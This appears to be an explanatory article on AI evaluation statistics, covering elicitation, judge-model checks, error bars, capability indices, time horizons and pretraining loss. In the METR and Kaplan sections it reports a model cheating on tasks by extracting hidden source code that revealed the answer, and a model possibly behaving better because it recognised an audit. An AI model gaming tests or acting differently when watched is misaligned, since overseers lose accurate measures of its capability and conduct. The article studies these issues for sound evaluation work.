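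A developer could abuse this freedom by spending two weeks tuning prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, grading both the same way, and announcing a misleading lead. The network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, so anyone with access to the records could spot the imbalance. It doesn't ask them to put equal effort into each model. An evaluator who wants to rank models could give each the same time and number of attempts, or publish the scores from one common prompt next to the tuned ones.

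### Elicitation and the three-way split

Elicitation is the adjustment of prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model is able to do. NIST calls it performance optimisation. In AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the techniques include:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts
- access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
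- generating several answers and choosing the best
- a scaffold, which is software that leads the model through repeated rounds of work
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's answers

AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. An evaluator who tries only one plain prompt may therefore see much less capability than a skilled user could get from the same model.

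The network defines elicitation by the level of performance that matters for the evaluation's purpose, which isn't always the highest possible score. A laboratory manager wants to know how well the model will handle the prompts that technicians actually write. A biosecurity official may want to know the upper limit, or what a particular kind of attacker could get the model to do. AISI relates its experiments to the skill, knowledge and computing power that different malicious users would have. Its protocol also calls for a baseline and a pilot study, and its researchers share failed attempts as well as successful ones.

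Too little elicitation underestimates a model. Too much of it on the same questions has the opposite effect, because the evaluator ends up choosing whatever happens to work on those questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to divide the items into three sets that share no data:

- an exploratory set of about two to five items, to see how the model behaves
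- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for trying out prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished and which alone supplies the reported score

The 300 biology questions might split into sets of 5, 225 and 70. If two questions are rewordings of each other, both should go in the same set.

Tuning a prompt and reporting the score on the same questions can inflate the score. Suppose an evaluator does this with 60 questions. The model gets 42 right and six wrong however the prompt is worded. It has an even chance on each of the other 12, and each change of wording changes those answers at random. No wording is better than another, and the model's true score is 80%. If the evaluator tries 20 wordings and reports the best result, that result will on average include about nine of the 12 uncertain questions right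 instead of six, by luck alone. The reported score will then be about 51 out of 60, or 85%, but the same wording would score about 80% on new questions.

If the evaluator had picked the wording on a separate tuning set, the five points gained by luck would have raised only the score on that set. A larger set also reduces the effect. The same search over 300 questions with the same proportions would add only two or three points. The network therefore treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

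The split leaves fewer questions for the final score, and a score from 70 questions is less precise than one from 300. With GPQA Diamond, the evaluation set would hold about 40 to 60 of the 198 questions, and a score on those is not directly comparable with published scores on all 198. An evaluator could avoid both problems by tuning on similar questions from elsewhere and keeping the whole benchmark for the final run.

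### Checking an automated grader

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer or run a piece of code against tests. This method is cheap and gives the same mark every time, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. A specialist can understand an unusual answer, but costs more and may disagree with another specialist. Evaluators therefore often use a language model as the judge, with a detailed rubric. This is somewhat circular, because the best automatic tools for deciding whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing are themselves language models. The network reserves judge models for items that a program can't verify, and tells evaluators to check the models' grades against human grades on a representative sample.

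Suppose a judge model has graded 1,000 free-form biology answers and passed 78% of them. The evaluator draws 100 of the answers at random, and specialists grade them without seeing the judge's marks.

| | Specialists pass | Specialists fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 10 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 18 |

The judge and the specialists agree on 88 answers out of 100. Two graders marking at random, with the same pass rates, would agree on about 63, so the judge does much better than chance. But it is too lenient, since it passed 80 answers and the specialists passed 72.

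The evaluator can use the sample to correct the judge's overall figure. The network suggests a technique called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is:

corrected score = judge's score on all answers + (human score on the sample − judge's score on the sample)

Here that gives 78% + (72% − 80%) = 70%.

This check is worth doing separately for each model. If the judge scores a model that writes long, confident answers eight points too high but accurately scores one that writes short answers, using it for both creates an eight-point error in the comparison, even though the grading rule is the same. If the evaluator rewrites the rubric after studying the disagreements, the new version needs to be checked against a fresh sample of human grades, for the same reason that a tuned prompt needs to be tested on fresh questions.

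Human checks can also find faults unrelated to leniency. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, tested whether several models steered home buyers by race when recommending houses. According to its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), people who audited the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

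### Records that allow a rerun

The network advises starting with small runs to catch bugs before paying for a full one. Evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failures, to look for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and quiet refusals, as well as signs that the model exploited a loophole or recognised the test. For a later rerun, they need to keep:

- everything the tested model received and produced, and its interactions with any test environment
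- the judge model's logs
- the model version and the provider
- the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact state of the evaluation software
- the prompt templates, sampling settings, reasoning effort and scoring rules
- a label for each run that shows whether it was for debugging, tuning or the final score

The test needs a version number so that readers can tell a bug fix from a change of design. Free software such as AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot handles errors and logging in a standard way, so evaluators don't have to write that code themselves.

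Even complete records don't guarantee the same score when a test is repeated, because outputs vary from run to run and a provider may alter or withdraw the model. If the outputs were saved, another evaluator can still grade them again without running the model. The judge may also become unavailable, a risk that NFHA identified as a significant problem in its housing tests. An evaluator who has kept the human-graded sample can at least test a replacement judge on the same answers.

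The network's guidance reports no trial in which separate teams followed the procedure and compared their scores. The individual steps have sound statistical and engineering justifications, but it is unknown how closely two evaluators' scores would agree if both followed all of them.

### What commenters asked NIST to change

NFHA and 17 other organisations thought the most consequential decisions come first, when evaluators choose what to measure. They wanted NIST to add tests for discrimination wherever civil rights law applies. Such tests can check whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently because of race or sex, or whether its outputs put one group at a disadvantage overall. The organisations also asked for public benchmarks in housing, lending, employment and similar fields, human review alongside automated scoring, a plan for replacing a judge model, and advice on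 what to do when a test reveals harm.

The later documents meet some of these requests. The network requires human checks of automated graders and recommends combining automated tests with other methods, but it has no guidance on discrimination and no plan for a judge's withdrawal. In August NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. A housing authority could use it to design a discrimination test, but would still have to do the work that NFHA hoped NIST would fund.

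Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The network recommends repeated runs but lets evaluators weigh how many to do against their budget.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) pointed out that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on test results, and that many of the people who read them have no technical training. It asked for guidance on evaluation for certification and for some recognition of these readers. The network's guidance doesn't help them much, since it leaves out how to interpret results. An insurer who receives a score produced by this procedure can find out exactly how the evaluator obtained it, but not whether the score is good enough to justify insuring the system.

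## Calculating a score and its uncertainty

The biology model's score varies from run to run, and it might vary more on a different set of 300 similar questions. An evaluator who reports 80% therefore needs to state how much the score could vary, and whether that range covers only repeated runs on the same questions or also different questions.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's report AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report under one name. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all possible similar questions. The laboratory manager needs generalized accuracy, since technicians won't ask the 300 questions in the test. Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the listed questions matter, as in a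 driving test with a published question set.

According to the official summary of AI 800-3, NIST's *New Report*, no single formula suits every evaluation, so evaluators should choose a measure that fits their goals and disclose the assumptions behind it. Generalized accuracy mainly assumes that the questions resemble a random draw from a larger population. For the biology test, that population is, at best, exam and textbook questions.

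### Two standard errors for one score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true value. In a large sample, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true value about 95% of the time.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. A model always answers 60 of them correctly, answers another 20 correctly half the time, and never answers the remaining 20 correctly. Its expected score is 60 + 10 = 70 correct answers, or 70%.

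For benchmark accuracy, the only source of error is the model's inconsistency. A question that the model gets right with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for each of the 20 uncertain questions and zero for the rest. The average over all 100 questions is 0.05. With n questions and K trials of each:

standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(0.05 ÷ (n × K))

One trial gives √(0.05 ÷ 100), or 2.2 percentage points. Ten trials give 0.7.

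Generalized accuracy has another source of error, because a different 100 questions might have been easier or harder. The 60 reliable questions lie 0.3 above the average of 0.7, the 20 uncertain ones 0.2 below it and the 20 impossible ones 0.7 below it. The variance between questions is therefore 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.16. Repetition reduces only the 0.05 that comes from inconsistency:

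standard error of generalized accuracy = √((0.16 + 0.05 ÷ K) ÷ n)

| Design | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one trial each | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 questions, ten trials each | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 100 questions, unlimited trials | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 similar questions, one trial each | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Ten trials of 100 questions and one trial of 1,000 questions both produce 1,000 answers, but the single trial has about two-thirds less error in generalized accuracy, because repeating questions doesn't reduce the error from using too few of them.

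Repetition helps less when the model answers each question more consistently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two trials per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds. In the 100-question example, repetition can cut the variance by at most about a quarter.

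Setting the temperature to zero is not a substitute for running more trials. If the model then always answered ten of the uncertain questions correctly and another ten incorrectly, the score would stay at 70%, but the variance between questions would rise to 0.21. The standard error of generalized accuracy would be 4.6 points however many trials the evaluator ran.

An evaluator who runs each question once can't calculate the 2.2-point standard error for benchmark accuracy, because they can't tell a lucky answer from a reliable one. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, gives 4.6 points, which is correct for generalized accuracy but about twice as large as it should be for benchmark accuracy. Treating ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent answers gives 1.4 points, which is wrong for both kinds of accuracy.

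### Related questions and very small tests

The usual formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If five biology questions concern the same failed experiment, a single error about the experiment may make a model miss all five. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which count such a group as between one and five questions, depending on how closely the answers agree. This roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

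The usual formula for the standard error tends to understate uncertainty on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. When a model gets every question wrong, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which could mislead someone assessing a dangerous capability. If a model fails all 20 tasks, the formula gives an interval containing only 0%, whereas the Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to about 16%.

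Some evaluators may be understating the uncertainty in their scores. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Solomon Messing found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40% to 60% too small.

### The mixed model and NIST's results

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate the generalized linear mixed model, a regression that other fields use widely but AI evaluators rarely do. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability plus the easiness of the question:

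log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + d, with d ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here p is the chance that the model answers the question correctly, a is the model's ability, and d is the question's easiness. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an average question (d = 0), 88% on an easier one (d = 1) and 50% on a harder one (d = −1).

Easiness is a random effect, which means the regression treats each question's easiness as a draw from a bell curve and estimates the curve's spread, σ. The evaluator can then average the chance of success over the curve, including questions that nobody has written. This average, the generalized accuracy, is about 70% when ability and spread are both 1. Evaluators can also add terms for other influences. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) adds one for the scaffold around an agent and others for interactions among models, tasks and scaffolds.

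NIST tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy but different margins of error. The simple average gave the widest margins, averaging over repeated trials narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further but required extra assumptions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its model beat a rival on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions without having shown that it would do better on similar ones.

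The difficulty estimates also showed that chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates, so either different questions are hard for models than for people, or the labels are inaccurate.

NIST compared two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid, results varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question. An evaluator with money for more testing would gain more from adding new questions in the penguin task, and relatively more from repeating questions in the logic task. NIST made the same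 kind of comparison between languages using Global-MMLU Lite, a set of multilingual exam questions.

### HiBayES for small amounts of data

A difficult agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run once, so evaluators may have only a few results in each category. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and free software from Britain's AI Security Institute for such cases. It also uses regressions with several levels, but it is Bayesian. The evaluator states in advance which values are plausible (the prior), and the software combines this with the results to give a probability for every possible value.

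Its main advantage with small samples is partial pooling, in which results from one category inform the estimates for others. Suppose a model solves three of four virology tasks but about 40% of tasks in other areas of biology. The virology results alone give an estimate of 75%, but it is based on only four tasks. If the results from other areas are given the weight of 20 earlier answers, eight of them correct, the pooled estimate is (8 + 3) ÷ (20 + 4), or 46%. HiBayES estimates this weight from the prior and from how much results differ between areas.

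A Bayesian result is also convenient for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. Suppose a safety framework requires new safeguards at a success rate of 25%, and a model solves seven of 20 tasks. If every success rate was considered equally plausible before the test, the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is 87%. If the model solves only five tasks, which is exactly 25%, that probability is 57%. The developer still has to decide what probability is high enough to act on.

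In one example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. It got about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions right. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, which is close to the reasoning score because most of the questions tested reasoning. HiBayES put overall performance about midway between the two domains, with a much wider interval. That midpoint is sensible if coding and reasoning matter equally, but averaging the two domain scores would give nearly the same figure. Two domains also provide little evidence of how much domains differ, so the width of the overall interval depends heavily on the prior.

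Luettgau and colleagues say the method works with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. None of their three examples tests this directly, because each uses thousands of answers. The example they describe as having little data has ten attempts by each model at each task, but 11,650 attempts in total.

Other researchers have used hierarchical Bayesian estimates to decide when to stop testing. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes software that keeps repeating questions with uncertain results and stops repeating the others. The paper reports that the software removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in a typical evaluation of 200 questions with ten trials each. The money saved could pay for more questions.

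### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A gets 240 of the 300 biology questions right (80%) and model B gets 228 (76%). If they had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 3.4 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −3 to 11. Since the interval includes zero, A's lead could easily be due to chance.

Because both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one model's result from the other's on each question. Questions that both got right or both got wrong cancel out, so only the disagreements count. The table shows two ways the same scores could arise.

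| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 222 | 208 |
| Only A right | 18 | 32 |
| Only B right | 6 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 54 | 40 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 95% interval for A's lead | 0.8 to 7.2 | −0.7 to 8.7 |

If the two models disagree on only a few questions, there is good evidence that A is better, but if they disagree on many, the result is inconclusive. A reader who sees only 80% and 76% can't tell how often the models disagreed, so Miller asks developers to report the standard error of the difference and the correlation between the two models' scores.

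Repeating each question helps more when comparing two models than when scoring one. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that similarly capable models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so pairing their results by question cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. Most of the remaining variation usually comes from inconsistency in each model's answers, which repetition can average away. On HumanEval, with 164 programming questions and a score near 50%, a difference had to reach about 11 points to be significant when Wang used one answer per question without pairing. Pairing alone reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

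Failing to find a difference between two models doesn't show that they are equal. Luettgau and colleagues treat performance as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. That rule seems unsafe with little data, since intervals of 20–80% and 25–75% would pass even though the evaluator had learned almost nothing. It is sounder to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and to claim equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit in either direction.

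### How many questions a difference needs

An evaluator can work out the number of questions before running the test. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none:

number of questions = 7.85 × variance of the question-by-question differences ÷ (difference to detect)²

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) gives the example of two models with true scores of 65% and 60%, whose results have a correlation of 0.3. Telling them apart requires 1,028 questions. If the variance stayed the same, a 10-point difference would require about 260 questions, and a one-point difference about 26,000.

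In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions if the evaluator has removed all inconsistency from the answers, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. With one answer per question and the inconsistency from his even-spread case, detecting the same difference would take almost 3,900. On a benchmark with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, he puts the smallest reliably detectable difference at 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

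Many published rankings depend on smaller gaps. Kotawala examined the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, and the number rose to six when he allowed for questions on the same subject being related. Long leaderboards also produce false positives. Ten models make 45 pairs, so about two pairs would differ significantly by chance even if all ten models were equally good. *evalci* (2026) corrected for this in another public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant.

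Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't reduce uncertainty that comes from elsewhere. Hardy and colleagues studied agent leaderboards, where a model's score also depends on its scaffold. They measured the reliability of rankings on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Reliability was at least 0.935 for rankings of models paired with particular scaffolds, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. An infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because the benchmarks included too few scaffolds.

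### When a model-based estimate misleads

A mixed model or HiBayES gets its extra precision from assumptions that AI test results often violate. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, Luettgau and colleagues found that models mostly passed or failed a task on every attempt. A standard binomial regression fitted this pattern worse than one that gave each task its own probability of success. The 100-question example is similar, with 60 questions always answered correctly and 20 never, so a bell curve would describe their difficulty badly.

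Partial pooling can hide an unusual strength. In the virology example, it reduced the estimate from 75% to 46%, which could be too low if the model really is much better at virology than at the rest of biology. A biosecurity official looking for that capability should also ask for the unpooled result and for testing on more virology tasks.

Item response theory, a related family of models from educational testing, also estimates ability and question difficulty together. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods were developed for. For example, a school exam may have thousands of candidates, while NIST's analysis had 22 models.

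Evaluators can check some of these assumptions by using the fitted model to simulate results and comparing them with the real ones. If the simulation produces many tasks with five successes in ten attempts and the real data have almost none, the model is wrong. Publishing the simple average next to the model-based estimate lets readers see how much the assumptions changed the answer.

### Precision is not validity

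None of these methods can show that a test measures the right ability. The textbook chapter *Validity* explains that more questions and tighter intervals reduce the error in estimating performance on similar questions, but don't show that the score extends to the underlying ability. Increasing the biology test from 300 questions to 3,000 would reduce the margin of error on its 80% score from 4.5 points to 1.4, but the score would still measure how well the model recognises correct answers to textbook questions.

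A systematic grading error doesn't shrink with more data either. In the earlier grading example, the judge model's grades on 1,000 answers gave a score of 78%, which the check against specialists lowered to 70%. The usual 95% interval around the judge's figure is about 75% to 81%, which excludes the corrected score. The corrected score has a much wider interval, about 63% to 77%, because the correction depends on only 100 answers graded by specialists.

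## Comparing models on a single capability scale

A score on 300 biology questions lets an evaluator compare only the models that answered those questions, and only while the questions are hard enough to distinguish them. MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, no longer distinguishes the best models, a problem testers call saturation. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A test can also be too hard to distinguish weak models. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

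Each test works only over a limited range of capability, so it can't show how far models have come in five years or whether a new model has passed an agreed level. Those comparisons need a scale that outlasts individual tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR's time horizon uses the time people need to do the tasks given to models, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

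### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group, calculates the ECI from scores on 41 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes. The first three rows below are Epoch AI's, and the last two use the same equation for this autumn's best models.

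| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 sharply, but it is almost useless for telling 169 from 174.

Two models can be compared on the scale even if they haven't taken the same test. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88% on it, which puts the newer model 20 points higher. The newer model scores 12% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 20 points above the newer model's capability. A third model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark is therefore 40 points above the old one. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so many chains of comparisons like this one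 contribute to each value.

The equation uses only the difference between C and D, so adding ten to every value would change no prediction. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 174 is not 16% more capable than one at 150. The two anchors have no margin of error, and every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a value of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get a value, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate.

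The latest record ECI score is 174, reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November 2026. A week later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) rated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2, but found that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees on real tasks. The previous record was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave that model 166. The three-point rise probably comes from refitting the index with new results, so anyone who quotes an ECI score should give its date.

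Lee's analysis also shows that an overall value can hide differences in specific skills. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering benchmarks. The software engineering scores would be more useful to a company choosing a programming assistant.

Google DeepMind, whose models appear on the index, funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, and some of the company's safety researchers helped write it. Epoch AI discloses this in its *Overview* and says it has full rights over the index. The code is public, so outsiders can rerun the calculation.

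### METR's time horizon

The ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how badly AI models do on it. METR, the non-profit evaluator, instead uses the time that a human expert needs to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

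Here t is the human working time for a task, h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply the success rate falls each time the task length doubles. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model then has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, 65% for a six-hour task and 77% for a three-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about two hours and 25 minutes or less. So a model with a 12-hour horizon can't be relied on to finish a day and a half of human work.

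The unit is easy to understand, but the estimates become less reliable as models improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take humans instead of measuring it. When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, there are too few failures to determine the task length at which its chance of success drops to half.

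In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that measuring those capabilities is becoming more difficult. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have horizons of about one working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

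The new task set includes much longer tasks than the old one, but the times humans need to complete them are estimates. Measuring a month-long task properly would mean paying several experts for a month each. This limits how useful the horizon is for safety decisions, which often depend on showing that a model can't do something. For Opus 4.6, the interval excluded a horizon of 100 hours but not one of 60. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releasing models partly by such upper limits, and suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved yet.

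Cheating can also change the estimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Suppose a model passes 12 of 20 day-long tasks, four of them by cheating. Counting those four as passes gives a success rate of 60% and a horizon longer than a day. Counting them as failures gives a rate of 40% and a horizon shorter than a day. Dropping them leaves 8 passes in 16 tasks, a rate of 50%.

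Some forecasters convert ECI values into time horizons and extrapolate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such conversions with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to treat a converted horizon as the length of job that an employee could delegate to AI. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the companies' everyday tasks are messier than METR's.

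### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how much probability a language model gave to each token that actually came next, in a text of N tokens that it had not seen before:

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.25, its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, which is equivalent to choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. A model that gives half the correct tokens a probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.125 also has a perplexity of 4, because the formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

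Developers can calculate perplexity without an answer key or a grader. They can do so after pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which trains it to solve problems and act as an assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

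He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code along with the proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the perplexity fell from 2.47 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 2.14 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

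In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz himself warns that models that divide text into tokens differently get different scores. For example, if one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and gives each a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4. A second model that splits the passage into 80 tokens and gives it the same total probability predicts it equally well, but has a perplexity of 5.7. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, though developers would still have to agree on a text.

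### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's losses too, called loss an excellent research tool, and gave three objections to basing a limit on it. The figures below are from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The last column is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses are comparable only within a company.

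| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

He first objects that loss doesn't reflect the capability that reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index values differ by up to 22 points. A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

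The second is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse with almost no downside. For example, it could change how the size of the training steps shrinks near the end of pretraining, or train partly on a different objective, and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so they wouldn't object. To get a lower score on a broad capability index, Kaplan argues, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie. That seems right for released models but less so for internal ones, which have no customers. A company could understate an internal model's capability by not trying very hard to elicit it.

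Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic gave four models the same later training and scored their misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better. The scores fell as the pretrained models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls these results preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit.

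The first objection is the best supported. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which could explain a gap of a few points but hardly one of 22. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are three points apart on AECI, and Epoch AI rates the two about equal, so the table gives little reason to rank one above the other.

Loss could still be one measure among several, which is closer to what Pachocki proposed. It is available earlier than any index of finished models, and Kaplan himself would keep it as an early warning. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), he would add an index such as the ECI, tests of models' ability to escape monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating its own development.

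### What a common factor stands for

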